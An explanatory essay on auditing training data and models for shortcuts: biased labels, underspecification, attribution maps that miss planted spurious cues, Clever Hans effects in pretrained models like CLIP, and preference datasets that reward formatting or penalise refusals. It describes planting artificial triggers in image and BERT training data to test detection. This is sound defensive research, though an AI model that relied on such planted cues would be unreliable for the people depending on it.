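A doctor would find nothing odd in either row, since illness counts most and past spending adds to it. But the two patients are equally ill, and if the program enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $16,000, only one of them gets in. The scores correctly explain a prediction of cost. They look sensible because illness raises both cost and need, so illness will have a high score in any good model of either.

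The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) warns that basic checks will not reveal this kind of label. Someone has to state what the algorithm should ideally predict, then find out which variable it does predict. In the guide's example, the head of the team using an algorithm says it predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material shows that "risk" means next year's cost.

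An auditor can compare alternative labels by experiment. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's predictions.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
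| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label changed the first two columns by only about four percentage points but nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. Attributions could also show which inputs, such as past spending, gain or lose importance when the label changes.

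The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new label included a measure of health and the test counted illnesses.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could understate need in the same patients as cost does. Ideally, the program would select the patients who would benefit most from extra care. That benefit, like the risk of sending an asthmatic home, depends on what would happen under different care, which the records don't contain.

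### When several rules fit the same data

A dataset can leave the task underspecified even when its label is good. In the earlier hospital example, the model was $F(o,t) = 0.1 + 0.2o + 0.6t + 0.1ot$, where $o$ is lung opacity and $t$ is the hospital's tag. If the opacity and the tag always occur together in the training data, a model that ignores the tag, $F'(o,t) = 0.1 + 0.9o$, fits equally well.

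| Opacity | Tag | In the data? | $F$ | $F'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 0.3 | 1.0 |

For an X-ray with both features, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.25 to the opacity and 0.65 to the tag under $F$, but 0.9 to the opacity and 0 to the tag under $F'$. Each attribution is faithful to its model. An auditor who saw only $F'$ would find nothing wrong and might approve the dataset, even though the same data could have produced $F$.

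Any function $0.1 + bo + ct + d\,ot$ with $b + c + d = 0.9$ also fits the data. Integrated Gradients assigns $b + d/2$ to the opacity and $c + d/2$ to the tag, so the data fix the total at 0.9 but do not constrain how it is split between them.

The split can depend on something as arbitrary as the starting values. Suppose a developer trains the simpler model $0.1 + bo + ct$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts $b$ and $c$ to reduce the error. Because $o$ and $t$ are equal in every training example, each step changes $b$ and $c$ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If both start at 0, both end at 0.45. If $b$ starts at −0.2 and $c$ at 0.2, they end at 0.25 and 0.65, which are the scores that $F$ gave.

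### Comparing retrained models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out performance. To test for this, they retrain a model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples). They confirm that the held-out scores are nearly the same, then run stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a behaviour the application requires. Large differences between the models on a stress test suggest that the data and training procedure don't determine that behaviour.

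One of their experiments used genetic data to predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group as its feature. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that used different variants from each group. The models did about equally well on held-out British people, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so picking the model that did best on the British test set gave little help in finding one that worked well for other groups. The researchers also found signs of underspecification in neural networks for photographs, medical images, text and health records.

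Retraining can help an auditor distinguish a badly specified label or set of inputs from a lack of relevant examples. If a misleading feature improves predictions of the label, as asthma did, well-trained models will all tend to use it. The rule-learning program, the logistic regression and the later transparent model all associated asthma with lower risk. Collecting more of the same records won't fix this, so the label or the inputs have to change. If the retrained models instead differ in how they use a feature, the data probably lack the examples needed to determine how to use it.

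But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the gradient descent example, every run that starts with both weights at 0 ends with the same 0.45 for each feature, even though the data don't determine the split. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that retraining explores only some of the possible models.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models that differed in their starting weights were almost equally accurate but often had markedly different attributions. On the image datasets, requiring higher accuracy barely improved the agreement, so an auditor can't resolve the disagreement by keeping only the most accurate models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that when models make the same predictions, much of the remaining disagreement between their attributions comes from the type of model, so it is worth retraining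 with more than one type.

Attributions can differ between models without the task being underspecified in a way that matters. If two neighbouring pixels are nearly identical in every real photograph, it makes little difference which one a model uses. The attribution method may also be unstable, particularly if it estimates Shapley values from a random sample. Repeating the calculation on a single model shows how much of the variation comes from the method.

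### Labelling the cases where the rules disagree

A difference between the rules matters only for inputs on which they give different answers, and an ordinary test set may have none, as in the chemistry data. The attributions suggest which two features to separate. The auditor can then look for X-rays with the tag and clear lungs, or with the opacity and no tag, perhaps at other hospitals, or create them by editing existing images.

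D'Amour and colleagues describe a related method called contrastive evaluation. Like an intervention test, it compares a model's outputs on an input and on altered versions of that input. If an alteration should change the answer, someone who knows the subject has to supply the new answer.

Suppose a radiologist says that X-rays with the tag and clear lungs should get the same low score as any other clear X-ray. In the general formula, their score is $0.1 + c$, so $c$ must be 0. This rules out $F$ but not $0.1 + 0.9ot$, which would miss pneumonia at every hospital without the tag. To exclude that function, the radiologist must also label X-rays with the opacity and no tag. If those should score 1.0, then $b = 0.9$ and $d = 0$, which leaves only $F'$.

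These labels determine both what the task is and which model fits it. Someone who wants the patient's overall probability of pneumonia might give the clear X-ray with the hospital's tag a higher score, because the hospital is legitimate information for that estimate. If the experts disagree about such cases, the project team needs to agree on the model's purpose before collecting more data.

The method also requires an expert who can work out the right answer from the input. A radiologist can often do that for an X-ray. For the pneumonia patients, the informative case would be an asthmatic whom the hospital sent home. A doctor reading the admission record could only estimate whether that patient would have survived. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to collect such data.

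## Can an audit find a flaw that nobody suspects?

An auditor must decide which feature to test before swapping markers, balancing a dataset or labelling the cases on which two rules disagree. Attribution maps would be most valuable for finding flaws that nobody has thought of. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the maps can reveal such flaws. In its example, an engineer receives a network that grades arthritis on knee X-rays and does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag.

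### Models with a planted flaw

Adebayo and colleagues planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one task, for example, the networks sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other two tasks were grading arthritis in knees and recognising ten breeds of dog.

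To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers computed a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and measured the share that the network then assigned to the marked class. They called a network flawed if this share was above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score is based on changing the images and observing the network's predictions, so it doesn't depend on any attribution map.

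They then made maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for 50 noisy copies of an image. To compare maps they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made four comparisons:

- **Known signal:** a flawed network's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag.
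- **Unknown signal:** a flawed and a normal network's maps of the same untagged image. If these look alike, an auditor who sees only untagged images has nothing to notice.
- **False alarm:** a flawed and a normal network's maps of the same tagged image. If these look alike, the normal network may seem flawed.
- **False alarm, ideal map:** a normal network's map of a tagged image, against the map that highlights only the tag.

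These are the average similarities for the tag, first for bone age and then for dog breeds:

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.77 |
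| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.81 |

### Do the scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal scores that the maps give no indication of a flaw the auditor doesn't already suspect. The scores for three of the four methods suggest otherwise. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three tasks, which is weak similarity or just above it on the researchers' own scale, so the flawed and normal networks had rather different maps even when the image had no tag. Only the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed similar, and those hardly change even when the network's weights are random.

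But the engineer can't compare two maps, because they have only one network and no clean version of it. Two normal networks with different starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps. The published tables don't include how similar those maps would be, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the flaw. The conclusion may well be right, but the scores support it only weakly.

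The unknown-signal comparison is also harsher than most dataset audits because it uses only untagged images, whereas some held-out images would normally have the tag. An auditor who opens those needs the flawed network's map to resemble the tag-only map more than a normal network's map does. On the hand X-rays, the flawed network's similarity is higher by 0.09 to 0.21. On the dogs, the difference is between −0.05 and 0.07, and with the plain gradient the normal network's maps are closer to the tag-only map. As in the watermark experiment with cats and dogs, the maps highlight a conspicuous mark whether or not the network relies on it. This seems to me a more serious problem than the unknown-signal scores.

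The blur is even harder to detect. Its known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, so an auditor who already suspected the blur could not have relied on the maps to confirm it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity scores themselves in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In a toy task with a planted stripe, maps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the unknown-signal measure, and ideal maps scored 0.991. Yet Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The similarity index presumably depends on details such as how the maps are scaled. If so, a fixed range for "weak" similarity doesn't mean much.

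Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell from a map whether the network behind it is flawed. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes, used the maps from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on maps from the rest. It was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures from the marked class with the artifact left out, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. The maps therefore contain traces of the flaw even when the image doesn't contain the artifact, though Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see these traces. An auditor can't easily use this result, because training the classifier requires dozens of networks with the same flaw, and building them requires already knowing what the flaw is.

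### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training examples, concept scores or, in the control condition, only the predictions.

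The concept scores came from a method called TCAV. Someone supplies example pictures of a concept, such as floppy ears, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal features that distinguishes them from other pictures. It then measures how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
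|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led the unwarned participants to reject the flawed model conclusively. Their median rating of it fell from 4 with predictions alone to 3 with any of the explanations. Participants who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4, so "ineffective" is slightly too harsh for those two methods. But a 3 means the participants were undecided, and a hospital might still go ahead with a model that its reviewers were unsure about.

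Among the warned participants, only TCAV users rejected the flawed model. TCAV can score a tag only if someone has supplied pictures of tags, so this success also depends on someone suspecting the tags. The median ratings are also coarse. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by largely the same team, reported more encouraging results for the maps but not for the people reading them. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, and the attribution maps emphasised the backgrounds. In a study with 54 participants, the median ratings for a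 flawed dog-breed model were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The corresponding ratings for a normal model were 4, 4 and 3. Most participants said that the flawed model's maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended the model.

The same participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that it predicted the wrong breed. The maps would have been little help, since in a related test the map for a mislabelled training image looked much the same as the map for the correctly labelled image (similarities of 0.73 to 0.99). Judging a model by its answers is sensible, but it does not protect against a model that relies on a shortcut.

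### Whether the maps mark a planted cue

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in the sky and bamboo experiment. A network trained on those pictures could also be accurate by using the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the animal wasn't necessarily wrong.

To avoid this problem, they gave photographs of birds random labels and then altered only the images with a positive label. They blurred the edges, dimmed the centre, shifted the colours in a stripe, added noise to a stripe or overlaid a watermark. Since the bird no longer predicts the label, a network with over 95% accuracy must be using the alteration, and nearly all of the attribution should fall in the area where the alteration can appear.

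None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in an area that covered 40% of the image. During training, attribution to the altered area should have risen along with accuracy, but it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. The methods were no more reliable for faint alterations, which people are most likely to need help spotting.

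In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They added artificial words to film reviews and online comments so that the label depended on one word, on a word that counted only if another was present, or on the order of two words. Models trained on the altered data were almost perfectly accurate on texts where only the planted rule gave the answer, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then measured what share of the planted words each attribution method ranked at the top.

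The best method depended on the model. For BERT, a transformer language model, the size of the gradient found at least 99% of the planted words on seven of nine datasets and 87% on the worst. On an older recurrent network (an LSTM), the same method found only about half of them when the rule involved two words. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them in BERT. Small choices mattered as well. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of measuring its length cut the share to between 34% and 46%. (All of these figures come from a single training run.)

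Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before the audit, in which the auditor trains a model that is certain to use a known feature and checks that the chosen method highlights it. The results of Bastings and colleagues suggest that the dry run should use the same kind of model and cue as the audit. A dry run can rule out a method that would miss a watermark, but it can't show that a method would find a kind of cue nobody thought to plant.

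An audit should also include a clean model. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* reports that explanations located the planted coughs in its emotional speech experiment with an average AUC of 0.92. In the example from a model trained without planted coughs, the explanation also gave the cough some importance, probably because coughs were rare in that model's training data.

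### When the cue is something missing

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that the maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If every positive image has a watermark, a network can classify an image as negative because it lacks one, and then there is nothing in the image to highlight.

Suppose a network's score for "malignant" is $M = 1 - p$, where $p$ is 1 if a skin photograph contains a coloured patch and 0 otherwise. For a malignant lesion without a patch, $M = 1$. With a patch-free baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $p$ an attribution of $(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$, although adding a patch would reduce $M$ to 0. A baseline with a patch would give $p$ an attribution of $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$, but an auditor would choose that baseline only if they already suspected patches.

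*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't require the auditor to suspect a flaw first. The auditor computes the attribution for one class on images from other classes. For a benign lesion with a patch, the attribution for "malignant" is $(1 - 0) \times (-1) = -1$, so the patch shows up as strong evidence against malignancy.

The researchers tested this on real photographs of skin lesions, after adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones. They trained one network without any repair, a second with a penalty for attributing "benign" to the patch, which is the usual repair, and a third with that penalty and another on the patch's attribution for "malignant". The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, and the share of attribution that fell on the patch when the test images had the same bias as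 the training images.

| Repair | Both classes, no patches | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Attribution on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 99% | 0% | 40% |
| Usual penalty | 77% | 88% | 17% | 8% |
| Both penalties | 81% | 88% | 43% | 7% |

An auditor who checked the second network with ordinary maps would see the patch's share fall from 40% to 8% and might well approve the repair, even though the network still misses 83% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them.

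Hesse and colleagues say that adding the second penalty removes the bias, because the third network's 81% on images without patches matches that of a network trained on unbiased data. That claim goes too far, since a patch still lowers the third network's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%. (Some of that drop might also occur in an unbiased network that had never seen a patch, but the paper doesn't report that figure.)

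Networks can also rely on the absence of a feature when nobody has planted a flaw. In a standard ImageNet network with 2,048 channels in its final layer, the researchers found patterns that suppressed 2,036 of them significantly more than random patches did. Features of one dog breed often suppressed a channel that responded to a similar breed, which is a good way to tell the two apart. So a negative score on another class's image indicates only a possible flaw, and someone still has to judge whether the missing feature should matter.

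### Searching without a suspect

An auditor could respond to these results by searching the whole dataset instead of reading maps one at a time. SpRAy does this without the auditor having to name a cue, which OSCAR requires. ACE cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as possible concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

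Newer methods look inside the network. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for concepts that a vision transformer uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased environment, but someone has to decide what counts as unbiased. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for spurious factors in how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The method needs no labels for the spurious cue, but the paper suggests that a domain expert inspect the factors before any are removed.

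Generated counterfactuals (edited inputs that change the prediction or remove a pattern) can also turn up cues that nobody named. The GANs in the COVID-19 audit altered laterality markers without instructions to do so. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole process:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
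2. The program runs each pattern on a sample of the training data and keeps those that are associated with a label in two separate parts of it.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits the pattern out while preserving the meaning, and a second language model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the label falls significantly, the classifier relies on the pattern.

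They applied the method to MNLI, a dataset for the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In MNLI, for example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction. Of ten patterns, the edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. On a sentiment task, the edits confirmed none, which is some reassurance that the method doesn't always find a problem.

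It is less clear whether UNMASK can find a flaw that nobody already knows about. Researchers had published on some of the patterns it found in MNLI, such as negation and word overlap between the sentences, years before the language model that proposed them was trained. A private dataset with an undocumented flaw would be a better test. The method can also find only patterns that fit in a line of code.

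The remaining option is to identify more possible flaws in advance. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist in which clinical experts flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but might occur with it, such as an instrument that surgeons use mainly at one stage of a disease. The data collectors then make sure that each flagged variable varies within every class. The checklist also recommends comparing the metadata with the labels, and altering suspected confounders to see whether the predictions change.

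Experts will leave things off such a list, and metadata contain only what someone chose to record. But a broad variable such as the hospital can stand in for many cues nobody would think to list. Few people would have named the lettering style of laterality markers as a risk before the COVID-19 audit, but a count of labels by source would still have shown that nearly all the positives came from different places than the negatives.

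## What changes with pretrained models and human preference data?

Counting labels by source covers only the data that the auditor has. Many developers now start from a model that someone else has pretrained on a large collection of images or text, and adapt it to their own task with a much smaller dataset. The pretrained model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developer trains a classifier on those numbers. If the representation contains information about the lettering on an X-ray but very little about the lungs, every classifier built on it may have the same problem, and the auditor can't find the cause by examining the smaller dataset alone.

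In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) looked for inherited shortcuts of this kind in models that learn without task labels. (The figures here come from their 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.) One of these models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. CLIP itself learns by matching internet images to their accompanying text.

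They used PubMedCLIP to build a COVID-19 classifier from a mix of NIH and GitHub X-rays, much like the pooled dataset in the earlier COVID-19 audit. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 NIH negatives in the test set but misclassified 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives (40%) as positive. With so few images, the true error rate on GitHub negatives could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be a serious fault that the balanced accuracy doesn't show.

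### Explaining why two images look alike to a model

An ordinary attribution explains a prediction, and a representation doesn't predict anything by itself. BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced, explains instead why two inputs have similar representations. It measures similarity with a dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. BiLRP runs LRP separately on each number in each list, then combines the scores:

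$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$th number in the representation of $x$, and $\otimes$ means multiplying every score for one image by every score for the other.

Suppose X-ray A has the representation $(3, 1)$ and X-ray B has $(2, 2)$, so their similarity is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$. In A, the first number comes entirely from some lettering and the second from the lungs. In B, the first number also comes from lettering, while the second comes half from lettering and half from the lungs. The two pieces of lettering together then contribute $3 \times 2 = 6$. A's lungs contribute 1 in combination with B's lettering and 1 in combination with B's lungs. Three quarters of the similarity therefore comes from the fact that both images have writing on them. (Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion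 pairs of pixels, so in practice the software adds the scores up into patches and leaves out the small ones.)

For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP attributed PubMedCLIP's similarity scores to text-like annotations that appeared in both. It is easy to see how the classifier could inherit this, because its output can be written as

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x_i) \rangle + \theta,$$

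a weighted sum of the similarities between the new X-ray and the training X-rays $x_i$. If the similarities come from lettering, so does the prediction.

BiLRP doesn't need labels, a record of where each image came from, or a particular later task. But it has LRP's weaknesses, and Clark and colleagues found that LRP highlights conspicuous marks whether or not a network has learned to rely on them. The X-ray maps alone can't rule this out. An experiment with photographs of trucks provides better evidence.

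### Trucks, fish and factory defects

Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers to sort ImageNet photographs into eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, using representations from four pretrained networks with the same architecture. The networks were CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins, and one trained with labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

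| Pretrained network | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, people in picture | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Some of the garbage truck pictures contain the corner logo that Anders and colleagues had already found. For one pair of these pictures, BiLRP highlighted the logo under CLIP but the truck itself under SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Because the pictures were the same, the logo's salience alone can't explain the difference. When the researchers added a similar logo to every test picture, only the CLIP classifier lost much accuracy, and 55.1% of its errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with under 15% for the other classifiers. This shift towards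 the logo's own class suggests that the CLIP classifier used the logo as a shortcut and wasn't just confused by an unfamiliar mark.

They then repaired CLIP rather than the truck classifier, by removing the channels in an early layer that responded most to text. With five channels removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with the logo. With 20 removed, both figures fell to 81.2%. The main advantage of repairing CLIP is that the repair carries over to every later task, but some of those tasks may need the model to read text.

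The fish results are less clear. Many of the photographs show a person holding the catch, and the BiLRP maps for all three unsupervised models highlighted the person more than the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues point to the lower accuracy of SimCLR and Barlow Twins on pictures with people, measured after reweighting the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the type of fish. But SimCLR did no better on pictures without people, and the supervised network did worse on them. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present. The pattern of errors is more convincing. In pictures with people, more than 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were misclassifications as one of the six kinds of fish most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

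Another test used D2Neighbors, a simple factory-inspection model that compares a photograph of a product with photographs of defect-free ones and flags the product if the closest matches differ too much. The researchers studied the five product types on which it worked well. To explain its decisions, they added a step that converts the image into frequencies, from broad shapes to fine grain, and back again. This step doesn't change the prediction, but it lets LRP score frequencies as well as pixels, which can expose a cue that has no particular location. The scores showed that part of the model's evidence was fine-grained noise.

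They then switched to resizing software that smooths images as it shrinks them. The images were cleaner, but the model missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, because smoothing had removed noise that helped push defective products over the threshold. Setting a new threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but adding a blur filter before training nearly eliminated it. Switching software lowered the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.80 without the filter, and from 0.94 to 0.93 with it.

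### Is the fault in the data or the learning method?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these faults come less from the data than from the learning methods, and they give a plausible mechanism for each. CLIP is trained to match pictures with text, and lettering and faces are useful for that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle will usually appear in both. The truck experiment supports their conclusion, because all four classifiers were trained on the same truck pictures and only one came to rely on the logo.

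However, CLIP differs from the other networks in its training data as well as its learning method, because it learned from a large collection of images and text from the internet. Only the network trained with labels had seen ImageNet's labels for trucks and fish, and training on those labels rewarded learning what a fish looks like. To isolate the effect of the learning method, someone would have to train all four networks on the same images and test them on classes whose labels none of them had seen.

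The X-ray example is even weaker because it has no comparison with a network trained with labels, and the smaller dataset was badly confounded. Every positive came from GitHub, while 94% of the negatives used for training came from the NIH. The earlier COVID-19 audit found shortcuts in networks that learned from labels on similar data, so the data could explain the result without any fault in PubMedCLIP.

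I think the truck shortcut needed both a representation that made the logo easy to use and a dataset in which the logo predicted the class. If the logo had been equally common on all eight kinds of truck, it would not have helped the classifier tell them apart. So calling the learning method the primary source of the shortcut seems too strong to me. But the argument still matters for judging whether a dataset is adequate, because a classifier's reliance on a shortcut doesn't show that its own training data are mainly to blame.

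An auditor can test this by training classifiers on the same dataset from several pretrained models. If only one of them uses the cue, replacing or repairing that model may take less work than collecting new data. If they all use it, the dataset is more likely the cause, although the pretrained models could share a flaw. Collecting more data may not help. In the extreme case where the representation is a single number $t$ that records only lettering, any linear classifier has the form $wt + \theta$, and no number of extra X-rays can make its output depend on the lungs.

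### Why word scores are hard to read for long answers

Chatbots are built on pretrained models too, and their output is harder to attribute. A method such as Integrated Gradients explains a single number, but a written answer is a long series of choices. The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for each. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) gets a single number by adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer,

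$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and attributes the total to the tokens of the prompt. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes attributions for each step and averages them. In both cases, opposite effects can cancel. If the word "briefly" in a prompt adds 2 to the log probability of one token and subtracts 2 from that of another, its overall score is zero, although it affected both.

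Keeping the steps separate avoids this but produces far too many scores to read. A prompt of 300 tokens and an answer of 500 give 150,000 pairs of a prompt token and an answer token, plus 124,750 pairs of an earlier and a later token within the answer. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue that an explanation is incomplete without the pairs within the answer. Suppose a word in the prompt gets 0.1 of the credit for a late token directly, and an earlier part of the answer gets 0.8. If the prompt word gets 0.9 of the credit for that earlier part, its full share is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Their method adds up the credit from all such paths.

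Scoring units of text larger than tokens also helps. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) links sentences in the answer to sentences in the prompt because scores for single tokens are noisy. But even a perfect explanation of one answer wouldn't show an auditor what the training data had rewarded.

### Describing what a preference dataset rewards

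Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly with preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers may train a reward model to predict these choices and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it, or train the chatbot on the pairs directly. They intend the chatbot to give better answers, but the task the data specify is to give answers that resemble the chosen ones, including in ways nobody meant to reward.

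Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, look for these unintended rewards without a list of suspects. Their method doesn't attribute a chatbot's output at all. It describes the differences between the paired answers and then checks which differences predict the choice:

1. Convert each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. Train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that has to reconstruct its input from only a few active features. Here it has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
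2. Ask a language model to describe each feature, based on five pairs in which it is strong. A typical description is "uses emojis". Have another model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep it only if the judgements correlate significantly with the feature.
3. Estimate how each feature affects the chance that people choose an answer, while holding the difference in length constant.

The first two steps don't use the annotators' choices, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to compare answers. If the answers being compared never differ in some respect, the dataset can't measure a preference about it. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers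 came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they varied more in content.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features that predicted people's choices:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 |
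| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (comments ranked by votes) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's users voted against refusals even when the request was toxic and the other answer was unsafe, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers that deflected such requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as is common, would train a model on contradictory preferences. Ravuru and Srivastava searched another preference dataset for surface patterns and also found length, formatting and refusals.

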